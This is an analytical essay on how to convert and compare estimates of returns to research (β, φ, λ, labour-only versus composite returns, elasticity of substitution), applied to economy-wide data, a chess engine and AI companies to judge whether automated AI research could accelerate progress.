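In the law for dA/dt, the absolute improvement per unit of time, growth theorists often write the exponent on A as φ (phi) instead of 1 − β. Then r is λ/(1 − φ), so a higher φ means a higher return. With λ = 1, the US β of 3.1 becomes a φ of −2.1. Research still improves the technology when φ is negative, but at this value the same researchers add 2.1 per cent less to it in absolute terms when it is 1 per cent better.

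The threshold for φ depends on who does the research. If the number of researchers is constant and AI does none of the work, growth is exponential at φ = 1, slows down below 1 and speeds up above it. If AI does all the research and its workforce is proportional to A, growth speeds up when the total elasticity, φ + λ, exceeds 1, so with λ = 1, φ only has to exceed 0.

The chess engine's φ is 0.52, far below 1, but its total elasticity of 0.92 is just short of the threshold for full automation. A reader who required φ = 1 in an automated field would set the threshold for φ far too high.

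Equal changes in φ do not produce equal changes in r. With λ = 1, raising φ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles r from 5 to 10, while raising it from −2.1 to −2.0 increases r only from 0.32 to 0.33.

### Falling research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of the technology divided by the effective number of researchers. If research productivity falls by 5 per cent a year, the same effective number of researchers produces 5 per cent less growth each year. Converting this rate of decline into a measure of the return requires the growth rate of output.

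With λ = 1, the Jones law gives

research productivity = g_A/I = θ A^(−β).

Since A grows at the rate g_A, research productivity falls at the rate d = β g_A. Therefore

β = d/g_A, and r = g_A/d.

The 2017 working paper contains enough information to compare several cases. Its β for the US economy is 3.4, slightly above the published 3.1.

| Output | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r = 1/β |
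| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US productivity | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields (first of two estimates) | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Employment at listed companies | 14.5% | 1.8 | 0.56 |

Research productivity falls faster for chips than for the US economy, yet the return for chips is about 17 times as high because transistor counts grow by 35 per cent a year and US productivity by only about 1.5 per cent. Corn's return of 0.14 matches GATE's figure for software only by coincidence, because GATE's 0.14 is a λ.

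When output grows at a constant rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research input grows, so the fall gives no information about output. For chips, Bloom and colleagues attribute the rapid fall to rapid growth in research, driven by strong demand for computing.

The same data can look much worse as a total multiple than as a change per doubling. According to Bloom and colleagues, doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Falling research productivity is therefore not evidence that r is below 1.

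The table's β of 0.2 for chips is rounded, and values from 0.15 to 0.25 would give returns from 6.7 to 4. Dividing the growth rates directly (35/6.8) gives a return of 5.1, close to the 5.2 that GATE takes from Davidson for hardware. The reciprocal of an average β also differs from the average return. The mean β for chips and the US economy is 1.8, whose reciprocal is 0.56, but the mean of their two returns is 2.6.

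Some estimates cannot be converted. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has shown little trend, so Bloom and colleagues measure output by the number of approvals instead of by percentage growth. They find that research productivity falls by 3.5 per cent a year, but they report no β because its value would depend on the units. In one of their two estimates for cotton, research productivity rises by 1.3 per cent a year and β is −0.9. Taking the reciprocal would give a negative return, although a negative β means that progress gets easier as the technology improves.

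Unlike the ratio of growth rates, the fall in research productivity gives the right β even when progress is speeding up or slowing down, provided λ is 1. Since the 1930s, US research effort has grown by 4.3 per cent a year, but research productivity has fallen faster, by 5.1 per cent a year, because productivity growth has slowed. With output growth of 1.5 per cent, the ratio of growth rates gives an r of 0.35, and the fall in research productivity gives 0.29.

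The calculation compares growth at two dates, and growth over short periods is noisy. Bloom and colleagues use averages over a decade. Erdil and colleagues estimate that this biases the US β by a few per cent, but they still advise against the method because the error can be larger elsewhere and an analyst with enough data can solve the law directly.

If λ is not 1, research productivity falls at the rate d = β g_A + (1 − λ) g_I. On a balanced growth path this rate equals g_I for every λ, so r = g_A/d still holds, but β = d/g_A does not.

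Bloom and colleagues also recalculated their results with research effort raised to the power 0.75. The yearly fall in research productivity for the US economy then shrinks from 5.3 to 4.1 per cent, which implies a β of about 2.6. The return is 0.75/2.6, which is again about 0.29. Using 1/β would give 0.38 and overstate the return.

### Conversion table

In this table, growth rates and rates of decline are continuous, and output means the level of the technology.

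| Form reported | Formula for r | Extra information needed | A higher figure means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output doubles n times per doubling of input | n | None | Higher return |
| Output rises m-fold per doubling of input | log₂ m | None | Higher return |
| Output scales as input to the power a | a | None | Higher return |
| Doubling times T_I for input and T_A for output | T_I/T_A | Balanced growth | Higher return for T_I, lower for T_A |
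| Yearly growth factors F_I for input and F_A for output | ln F_A/ln F_I | Balanced growth | Higher return for F_A, lower for F_I |
| β | λ/β | λ (1 in Bloom and colleagues); β above 0 | Lower return |
| φ | λ/(1 − φ) | λ; φ below 1 | Higher return |
| Each doubling of output needs f times as much research as the last | 1/log₂ f | λ = 1 | Lower return |
| Research productivity falls at rate d | g_A/d | g_A; λ = 1 or balanced growth | Lower return at the same g_A |
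| Research productivity halves every H years | g_A H/ln 2 | g_A; λ = 1 or balanced growth | Higher return at the same g_A |

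## Counting research input as people, authors, dollars or tests

The conversions so far change how an author writes r but not the data. Authors also differ in what they put in the denominator. Nobody can observe research effort directly, so analysts use a proxy that they can count and expect to grow with effort.

A proxy does not have to include everyone. If one researcher in ten publishes, and that share never changes, authors and researchers grow at the same rate and give the same r. The trouble starts when the proxy and the true input grow at different rates. On a balanced growth path, an analyst can switch from one input to another with the formula

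r (new input) = r (old input) × growth rate of old input / growth rate of new input.

The formula still works away from a balanced path if one input is always a fixed power of the other, as in the earlier adjustment of headcount for duplicated work. Switching inputs then multiplies λ and r by the same factor and does not affect β.

### Tests of a chess engine

Among the software fields that Erdil and colleagues studied, only chess has a detailed record of both input and output. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, test proposed changes to its code on a public system called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues measure research input as the number of tests Fishtest completes per day, averaged over the previous 30 days, and compare it with 255 measurements of the engine's efficiency.

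Their fit gives a λ of 0.392 (standard error 0.079), a β of 0.476 (0.066) and an r of 0.825 (0.15). If the errors are roughly normal, the 90 per cent interval for r runs from about 0.58 to 1.07, so the data do not rule out a value above 1. Epoch AI still puts more weight on this estimate than on those for other software, because chess has the best data.

An input measure should at least predict progress better than the assumption that research has no effect. Erdil and colleagues checked this for the test count by fitting the law to the first 80 per cent of their observations, once with λ free and once with λ fixed at zero, and comparing how well the two versions predicted the rest. The later data were about 16 times as likely with λ free, which they consider a slight advantage. They chose the 80 per cent cut-off so that the first part of the data would include the jump in 2020 from the new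 neural network.

The fit does not show whether the number of tests measures labour or computing. Each test needs a developer with an idea and computers to try it on. If ideas are scarce, the number of tests depends on the number of developers and the time they put in. If proposed changes have to queue for machines, it depends on the supply of computing. Statistically, detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many games, so a test of a mature engine may also use far more computing than a test of an early one.

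The estimated return depends heavily on which input is counted. In the chess result, r is 0.825 for tests. If the number of tests rises with the square of the number of developers, r for developers is 1.65. If computing rises with the square of the number of tests, r for computing is 0.41. An analyst applying the chess result to automated research has to decide which of these inputs AI would multiply, because AI developers could propose more changes than a fixed stock of computers could test.

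### Authors and a single growth rate

For computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming, Erdil and colleagues count the different people who published papers on each subject. They select the papers using subject tags in OpenAlex, a database of research papers. The doubling times in the last column follow from the growth ratios given earlier.

| Field | Tags on the papers counted | Period of efficiency data | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every |
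| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | Computer vision and deep learning, both required | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months |
| SAT solvers | Boolean satisfiability problem | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years |
| Linear programming | Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years |

The prior for r had a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.027 to 37.5, so it ruled out very little. A single observation narrowed the range considerably. The next table gives the updated medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

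| Field | r | λ | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) | 0.99 (0.22 to 4.05) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.65) | 1.02 (0.21 to 3.91) |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.31) | 0.65 (0.14 to 2.89) |
| Linear programming | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.77) | 1.29 (0.25 to 4.95) |

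All four medians for r are above 1. In vision and reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the probability lies above 1, compared with about half in linear programming. Only the result for SAT solvers is statistically significant, with an interval that starts at 1.28, although Epoch AI's summary describes none of the four as significant.

The intervals hold only if the number of authors is the right measure of research input. Erdil and colleagues warn that their results are sensitive to this choice and that they have too little data to compare alternatives. With only one growth rate for efficiency, some combination of λ and β will fit almost any growing series of inputs, so a good fit is not evidence that the series is the right one. The input used in the chess estimate did pass a test that it could have failed.

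Counting authors can bias r in either direction. Someone who helps with one paper counts as much as someone who works on the subject full time, so if a fashionable field attracts many occasional contributors, the number of authors grows faster than effort and r comes out too low. r comes out too high if companies hire more researchers but let fewer of them publish, because the number of authors then grows more slowly than effort.

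Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 study has the same weakness. According to Chan and colleagues, it measures research labour by counting the different authors who have published in a field. Its central estimates of r for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, of which only the last excludes 1.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate a tenfold speed-up in 17 months. If effective research labour in the three subfields had grown twice as fast as the number of authors, the central estimates would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, and the same model would predict a slowdown. Nobody has shown that labour grew that fast, but the published intervals do not account for the possibility.

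### How widely to draw the field

A count of researchers depends on who is included. Suppose that a technology doubles three times while the number of specialists working on it rises from 10 to 80. The specialists have also doubled three times, so r is 1. If we instead count the wider field, which includes the specialists and grows from 1,000 to 2,000 people over the same years, the input has doubled only once and r is 3. Erdil and colleagues describe a real choice of this kind in chess, between counting the people working on the leading engines and counting everyone in the world who does research on game-playing programs. The choice matters most in a young field, where the narrow group starts small and can grow very fast.

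Chan and colleagues point out that the boundary causes an error in r only if the numbers of people inside and outside it grow at different rates. A very large wider field therefore does not in itself distort r. If the wider field had grown from 1,000 to 8,000, both counts would give an r of 1.

The true input probably lies between the two counts, because outsiders contribute something but less per person than specialists. If an outsider's work is worth one hundredth of a specialist's, the 990 outsiders at the start count as 9.9 specialists and the 1,920 at the end as 19.2. Effective input then grows from 19.9 to 99.2, and r is 1.29. If an outsider's work is worth a tenth of a specialist's, r is 2.27. Nobody has measured these weights for AI, and a database of authors contains no information about them.

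The choice of tags may explain part of the gap between vision and SAT solvers. For vision, Erdil and colleagues also require a deep learning tag, which leaves out vision researchers who use other methods. Deep learning was still a small part of the field in 2012, so their count starts from a low base. If the number of vision authors using any method had doubled every three years, the growth ratio would be 4 instead of 1.45. For SAT solvers, they count everyone who writes about the satisfiability problem, including theorists who never build a solver. If the number of people who build solvers had doubled every four years, the ratio would be 2 instead of 4.17. These growth rates are invented, but together they would reverse the ranking of the two fields.

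Bloom and colleagues ran into the boundary problem too. They gave up on studying the falling price of light because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they did not know how to build a series that covered all the relevant research. So the fields with published estimates are partly those where a boundary looked easy to draw. Even for these fields, Guzey and colleagues argued in 2021 that the findings of Bloom and colleagues change under other reasonable measures of input, especially for computer chips.

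For AI companies, a narrow count probably includes only their own staff, and a broad one adds the academics whose ideas they use. If company staff have grown faster than academia, the narrow count gives the lower estimate of returns. A forecaster studying what happens when one company automates its own research may prefer the narrow count because AI would take over those jobs. But past progress also drew on outside work, so dividing that progress by the company's staff growth alone credits the staff with the outsiders' contribution.

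### Spending and the price of research

Spending data avoid some of these problems, since a budget covers full-time staff, occasional contributors and equipment in a single unit. But spending can grow because a company buys more research or because each unit of research costs more. If a company employs N researchers at an average wage w, its spending is S = wN. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

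g_S = g_w + g_N.

With several inputs, the same step gives a weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth in each input's price and quantity by that input's share of spending. The weighted price growth is the inflation rate for research, and subtracting it leaves the growth in real research input:

real input growth = spending growth − input price growth.

These have to be continuous growth rates.

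If a laboratory doubles its staff while average pay rises 1.5-fold, its spending triples. Suppose its output also triples. Using headcount as the input gives an r of ln 3 / ln 2, or 1.58, while using undeflated dollars gives ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. Subtracting pay growth from spending growth gives ln 3 − ln 1.5 = ln 2, which brings r back to 1.58. Correcting for consumer prices instead would hardly help. If they rise by 3 per cent, r is 1.03, because consumer prices have little to do with what this laboratory pays for research.

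Dividing by average pay assumes that researchers' average ability hasn't changed. If half of the pay rise, measured in logarithms, went to attracting more able people, effective labour grew by a factor of 2 × √1.5, or 2.45, and r is 1.23. An analyst who has only the headcount and the pay bill can't tell how much of the pay rise reflects greater ability.

Higher spending can also raise researchers' pay. When a field already employs most of the people who can do the work, doubling the budget buys less than twice as much research. GATE allows for this with a factor of 0.35 for converting money into labour. Erdil and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where research spending is already large, as in chips or the whole economy.

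Bloom and colleagues measure research input in the US economy by dividing national investment in intellectual property by a skilled wage, the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education. This input grew by 5.15 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity grew by 1.41 per cent, so the ratio of productivity growth to input growth was 0.27. Without dividing by the wage, the return would look much lower. If skilled pay had risen by 5 per cent a year, for example, spending would have grown by about 10 per cent a year, and the ratio would be 0.14.

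Later authors describe this input differently. Erdil and colleagues call it an estimate of the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call it dollars of research spending and point out that it includes physical capital as well as labour. It is best understood as the number of skilled workers that the whole research budget could have hired, including the part spent on equipment.

The wage series also has faults. Graduates were a much smaller group in 1949 than in 2015, and if the average graduate has become less exceptional, graduate pay has risen more slowly than the wage of a researcher of constant ability. Dividing research spending by graduate pay then overstates the growth of research input and makes r too low. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2023 that a similar problem arises when a growing research sector has to hire people less productive than those it already employs.

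### Why AI research has no ready deflator

A wage deflator works reasonably well if wages make up most of the cost of research or if other prices rise in line with wages. AI research meets neither condition, because computing takes up much of the budget and, as Cunningham and colleagues note, its price falls rapidly while wages do not. They conclude that no existing price index fits AI research.

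To see how much this matters, suppose an AI company triples its research spending in a year, while pay for equally able staff rises by 20 per cent and the price of computing falls by 30 per cent. Training efficiency also triples. Each row of the table assumes a different price index is correct.

| Price index | Growth factor of real input | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Wages only | 2.50 | 1.20 |
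| 75% wages, 25% computing | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| 50% wages, 50% computing | 3.27 | 0.93 |
| 25% wages, 75% computing | 3.75 | 0.83 |
| Computing only | 4.29 | 0.75 |

The same company's r can be above or below 1 depending on how its budget is split between people and computers. Adjusting spending for wage growth alone, as Bloom and colleagues did for the US economy, gives the highest r because it treats computing prices as if they had risen with wages.

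An analyst therefore needs the budget shares as well as the prices. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With that weight, r in the example would be 0.86. But the share may differ for a company's whole research budget, and it changes as companies buy more computing. The analyst also has to choose a unit of computing, because the price of an hour on a new chip can stay the same while the price of each calculation falls.

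### What the published data can convert

Author counts are the easiest inputs to revise. Erdil and colleagues published their tags and code, so anyone can redefine a field and recount its authors. The growth ratio changes in inverse proportion to the growth rate of the new count, but the medians in the table need a new fit because they also depend on the prior. Anyone can also divide the US spending data by a different wage, as Bloom and colleagues did with their two alternative series.

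Existing data cannot be used to convert the author-based estimates into returns per researcher at an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues found estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, mostly for periods between 2022 and 2025. These figures include employees who do no research, and they mostly cover different years from the data on vision efficiency, which run from 2012 to 2022. Dividing the growth in vision efficiency by the growth in staff would give an r between 0.84 and 1.33, but because of these mismatches the result would not measure returns per researcher.

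Even for matching years, staff growth of two- to threefold would leave r anywhere between 1 and 1.58 if efficiency triples each year. Data on the companies' other inputs are no better. Cunningham and colleagues found estimates of several companies' spending on research computing, but no series over time, and no data on what companies spend running AI systems for research. They ask companies to publish their annual research spending with their own price index. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring reports from which analysts could estimate the returns. They say these estimates need figures on how each company divides its research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

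Converting the chess estimate from tests to developers takes less information, but the test count alone is not enough. An analyst would also need to know how many people worked on Stockfish over the same years and how much time they gave. That information could remove the apparent difference between chess and vision. Tests grew by 23 per cent a year. If the number of developers grew by about 13 per cent a year, and tests rose as a fixed power of that number, the return per developer would be 1.44, the same as the median for vision authors.

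## Returns to labour alone and returns to all inputs together

AI companies have been hiring researchers and buying computers at the same time. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff therefore credits the staff with whatever the extra computers contributed. An analyst can avoid this by counting computing as an input, but the result then describes the return to expanding all inputs together, not what automated researchers could achieve on existing computers. With the figures available for one AI company, returns range from 0.32 to 1.29, depending on which return is calculated.

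### Three returns from the same growth rates

The simplest way to combine labour and computing is a Cobb-Douglas index, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results:

R = L^s K^(1−s)

Here R is composite research effort, L is research labour, K is the computing used for research and s is the labour share. One per cent more labour raises R by s per cent, and one per cent more of both inputs raises R by one per cent. The exponents on L and K add up to 1 by convention. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody observes R directly, so λ can account for any loss from expanding both inputs together. Their version also includes the computing that runs AI researchers, which they think was a small input until coding agents spread.

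Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

g_R = s g_L + (1 − s) g_K.

On a balanced growth path, the *composite return* is r = g_A/g_R. Now suppose that labour permanently rises by 1 per cent while computing stays the same. Effort rises by s per cent, and the technology ends up r × s per cent better. This is the *labour-only return*:

labour-only return = composite return × labour share.

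The *labour growth ratio*, g_A/g_L, is a different quantity because it holds nothing fixed. Multiplying it by s g_L/g_R, the share of the growth in effort that came from labour, gives the labour-only return.

Besides their author-based estimates, Ho and Whitfill calculated a return from data on OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. They estimated that training efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year (3-fold annually), OpenAI's spending on computing at 1.3 (3.7-fold) and its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). They gave computing a weight of about 0.67 and labour the remaining 0.33, so composite effort grew at 0.33 × 0.85 + 0.67 × 1.3 = 1.15 a year.

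| Return | Calculation | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour growth ratio | 1.1/0.85 | 1.29 | Growth of efficiency relative to staff, while computing also grew |
| Composite return | 1.1/1.15 | 0.96 | Long-run gain from 1 per cent more staff and 1 per cent more computing |
| Labour-only return | 0.96 × 0.33 | 0.32 | Long-run gain from 1 per cent more staff on the same computers |

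Multiplying 1.29 by the labour share of 33 per cent would give 0.43, which is too high. Computing grew faster than labour, so labour supplied only 24 per cent of the growth in effort.

All three values treat ideas from outside OpenAI as if the company's own inputs had produced them. The computing figure is also based on spending, so it understates growth in the amount of computing if prices fell. If prices fell by 30 per cent a year, computing would have grown at 1.66 instead of 1.3. The composite return would then be 0.79 and the labour-only return 0.26.

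### Which return has to exceed 1

Suppose that AI systems take over all research labour, so that L = kA, while the computing for experiments stays fixed. Putting the Cobb-Douglas index into the Jones law gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) [(kA)^s K^(1−s)]^λ = constant × A^(sλ−β).

Progress accelerates if sλ exceeds β, that is, if the labour-only return, sλ/β, exceeds 1. On the OpenAI figures, this return is 0.32. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency would take about 64 per cent longer than the one before. An analyst who used the labour growth ratio of 1.29 instead would predict that each doubling takes 14 per cent less time than the last.

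Ho and Whitfill apply the same correction to their author-based estimates, cutting each to a third, which lowers the central values to between 0.4 and 0.63. This correction assumes that the number of authors tracks composite effort. If it tracks labour alone, and computing grew relative to labour as it did at OpenAI, the estimates should instead be multiplied by 0.24, which lowers them further.

Chan and colleagues use those author-based estimates without the cut. They explain in a note on r that they consider increases in labour only, whereas the spending measure used by Bloom and colleagues includes equipment. They conclude that their r is lower than it would be if all inputs increased. This is true of the labour-only return, which is the composite return multiplied by a share below 1, but not of the labour growth ratio, which is higher than the composite return whenever computing has grown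 faster than labour. At OpenAI, the labour growth ratio is 1.29 and the composite return is 0.96. If OpenAI's computing had grown at a rate of only 0.5, the composite return would have been 1.79, which is higher than the labour growth ratio.

A reader could wrongly conclude from the note that the estimates already account for a fixed stock of computers, but computing grew fast in the years they cover.

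### Weights inferred from budgets

The labour-only return depends heavily on the labour share, and nobody has measured that share in an experiment. Analysts usually infer it from budgets. If the last million dollars that a company spent on computing produced more research than the last million it spent on staff, the company could move money from staff to computing and get more research for the same total. A company that minimises its costs keeps moving money until the last dollar produces the same amount in both uses. With w for the wage and p for the price of a unit of computing, this condition is

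sR/(wL) = (1 − s)R/(pK), and therefore s/(1 − s) = wL/(pK).

The labour share then equals labour's share of spending. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing, so computing made up 59 per cent of the total. Ho and Whitfill raise this to about 75 per cent when they count only research staff, add pay in shares and include a broader set of research costs. Their figure of 0.67 is the midpoint of these two percentages.

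The equality fails if a company cannot buy as much of an input as it wants at the going price. When chips are scarce, the last dollar spent on computing may produce much more than the last dollar spent on staff, and computing's share of the budget understates its weight. The share overstates computing's weight when good researchers are scarce, or when a company buys computers now for use next year. Cunningham and colleagues argue that budgets remain informative even if a company has not found the cheapest mix of inputs, because they show what the company believes each input is worth. But a budget shows those beliefs only if the company was free to act on them, and the beliefs can be wrong.

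The resulting error could be large. Suppose that doubling a laboratory's researchers would multiply its effective research effort by 1.5, while doubling its computing would multiply it by 1.18. The weights would then be about 0.71 for labour and 0.29 for computing. If the laboratory spent 3.5 times as much on computing as on researchers, weights based on its spending would instead be about 0.22 for labour and 0.78 for computing.

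Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) give computing a much lower weight in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They model AI research with a Cobb-Douglas function of computing capital and the number of people in relevant occupations. Labour's weight is the share of an industry's value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) that goes to employees, and capital's weight is the rest. This gives capital a weight of about 0.45 in the US economy as a whole and about 0.20 in research and development organisations. They state that this method assumes that managers choose the best combination of inputs and that competitive markets set wages and the return to capital.

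The weight of 0.20 explains why AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years while computing resources have doubled about every two. At that weight, each doubling of computing raises output by a fifth of a doubling, so output doubles after five doublings of computing. Douglas and Verstyuk did not choose the weight to fit this pattern. But AI benchmarks improved much faster, with doubling times of 2.5 to 3 years, and patents also grew much faster after 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that a growing share of the world's computing went to AI in those years, a shift that their computing series leaves out.

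The figure of 0.20 is probably too low for a modern AI company, because it is an average over research organisations, most of which rely far less on computing. The method would also miss much of what an AI company spends on computers, because value added excludes rented computing, which counts as a purchase from another firm.

Another approach is to ask how much slower researchers would work with less computing. People in online discussions sometimes guess that they would be 2.5 times slower with a tenth of their computing, which corresponds to a weight on computing of log 2.5/log 10, or 0.40.

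The next table applies these weights to the OpenAI growth rates.

| Weight on computing | Basis | Composite return | Labour-only return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | Value added in research organisations | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| 0.40 | Guess about working with a tenth of the computing | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.59 | OpenAI's salaries and research computing | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | Ho and Whitfill's central value | 0.96 | 0.32 |
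| 0.75 | Broader count of OpenAI's research costs | 0.93 | 0.23 |

The composite return hardly changes, because staff and computing grew at fairly similar rates, so their weighted average is similar whatever the weights. The labour-only return changes fourfold, because it depends directly on the labour share. Even with the lowest weight on computing, the labour-only return stays below the threshold of 1. At these growth rates, it would pass the threshold only if the labour share exceeded 84 per cent.

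### A multiplier mistaken for an exponent

An informal calculation that forecasters have discussed online shows how easily the weights can go into the wrong formula. It assumes that training efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, computing fourfold and research labour 1.6-fold, with weights of 0.4 for computing and 0.6 for labour. The original version looked for a constant c such that

3.5 = c × 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6,

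which gives c = 1.52. It then took the effect of doubling labour to be 1.52 × 2^0.6, or 2.3. Since this is more than 2, it concluded that automated research would speed itself up.

Like a ratio of percentage increases, c depends on the length of the period. Over six months, the same growth rates give c = 1.23, and doubling labour appears to multiply efficiency by 1.87, which is below the threshold. Over two years, the result is 3.5.

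A reply in the same discussion corrected this by putting the return in the exponent. Composite effort grows at 0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln 1.6 = 0.84, so the composite return is ln 3.5/0.84, or 1.5. Multiplying by the labour share gives a labour-only return of 0.9. Doubling labour then multiplies efficiency by 2^0.9, or 1.87, in the long run, so progress slows down. The match between 1.87 and the six-month figure is a coincidence. If efficiency grew fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the labour-only return would be 0.99, so small changes in the calculation's inputs can determine whether progress slows down.

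The 1.6-fold growth in labour is an assumed yearly doubling of the workforce, raised to the power 0.7 to discount for duplicated work. If better software supplies more researchers instead of faster ones, the same discount applies to them, and the return per researcher is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63.

### Weights that change as labour grows

A Cobb-Douglas index assumes that the labour share stays the same whatever the ratio of researchers to computers. Economists describe departures from this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs raises the amount of computing per researcher by σ per cent. At σ = 1, the shares stay constant. Above 1, labour and computing are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and adding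 more of one helps less unless the other also increases. At σ = 0, the company must use them in fixed proportions.

The usual formula with a constant elasticity of substitution is

R = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ (gamma) sets the weight on computing. The ratio of the labour share to the computing share is then proportional to (L/K)^((σ−1)/σ). For σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so doubling labour halves this ratio. For σ = 2 the exponent is 0.5, and doubling labour raises the ratio by 41 per cent.

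In the table, labour increases while computing stays fixed, starting from a labour share of one third and Ho and Whitfill's composite return of 0.96. Each cell shows research effort relative to the start, followed by the labour-only return at that point.

| Labour relative to the start | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00; 0.32 | 1.00; 0.32 | 1.00; 0.32 |
| 10 | 1.43; 0.05 | 2.15; 0.32 | 2.96; 0.59 |
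| 100 | 1.49; 0.005 | 4.64; 0.32 | 16.0; 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.50; 0.0005 | 10.0; 0.32 | 126; 0.90 |

With σ = 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could raise effort by only 50 per cent, so the labour-only return falls towards zero as the workforce grows. An estimate made with today's workforce is therefore a poor guide to the return with a much larger one. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, a leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people that such companies employ now. Full automation could therefore move a company from the first row to the last almost at once.

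Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software progress becomes explosive under full automation with fixed computing. Written in terms of the returns used here, their conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive progress |
| --- | --- |
| σ above 1 | Composite return above 1 |
| σ = 1 | Labour-only return above 1 |
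| σ below 1 | β below 0, so that progress gets easier as software improves |

The condition for complements is very demanding, because if it held, progress could accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition fairly implausible.

These conditions describe the long run, and progress can behave differently at first. Suppose the composite return is 1.5 and the labour share starts at one third, so the labour-only return starts at 0.5. If σ is 2, progress slows until labour has grown 16-fold, then accelerates. If σ is instead 0.5 and the labour share starts at 0.8, the labour-only return starts at 1.2, and progress accelerates until labour has doubled, then slows.

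### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They have 27 observations, each for one company in one year, of which DeepMind supplies 11. If companies minimise costs, then

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/p).

σ is the slope of a line relating computing per employee to the relative price of labour. Whitfill and Wu let each company have its own constant, so the estimate relies on changes within companies. The estimated slope is 2.58, which would make labour and computing strong substitutes.

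This version treats every unit of computing as equally useful whatever the size of the largest models. But if researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, bigger models make each test more expensive. In their other version, Whitfill and Wu replace computing with the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run:

E = x × K_research/K_training.

Here K_training is the compute used to train the company's models, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. This change adds training compute to the estimation as an extra variable, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments have to grow in fixed proportions.

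Labour's share of spending fell, and the explanation differs between the two versions. If computing is the input, companies shifted spending towards it as it became much cheaper relative to wages, as they would if it were a substitute for labour. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. If experiments are the input, companies spent a growing share on them despite the rising expense, as they would if experiments and labour were complements.

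Whitfill and Wu note that if the version with raw computing were correct, adding training compute as a variable should not have changed the slope, but it did. This counts against that version, though the version with experiments could also be wrong.

They describe the results of their several checks as qualitatively similar. In the version with experiments, every estimate of σ is close to zero or negative. The version with raw computing is less robust. With data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be 1 or lower. With a different calculation of computing prices, σ is 0.89, which implies that the inputs are complements, though it is close to the Cobb-Douglas case.

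The data are also thin. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that suggests nearly the opposite for the same company and year, with 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute going to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

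An error in the ratio does not matter if the ratio stayed constant, because it only changes the constant in the equation. But a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, unless researchers got better at extrapolating. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate for experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Taken literally, the result is also hard to reconcile with the history of AI. If the number of experiments was constant and more labour could not substitute for them, research effort hardly grew, yet efficiency kept improving at a steady rate. In the Jones law, that would require a β of about zero.

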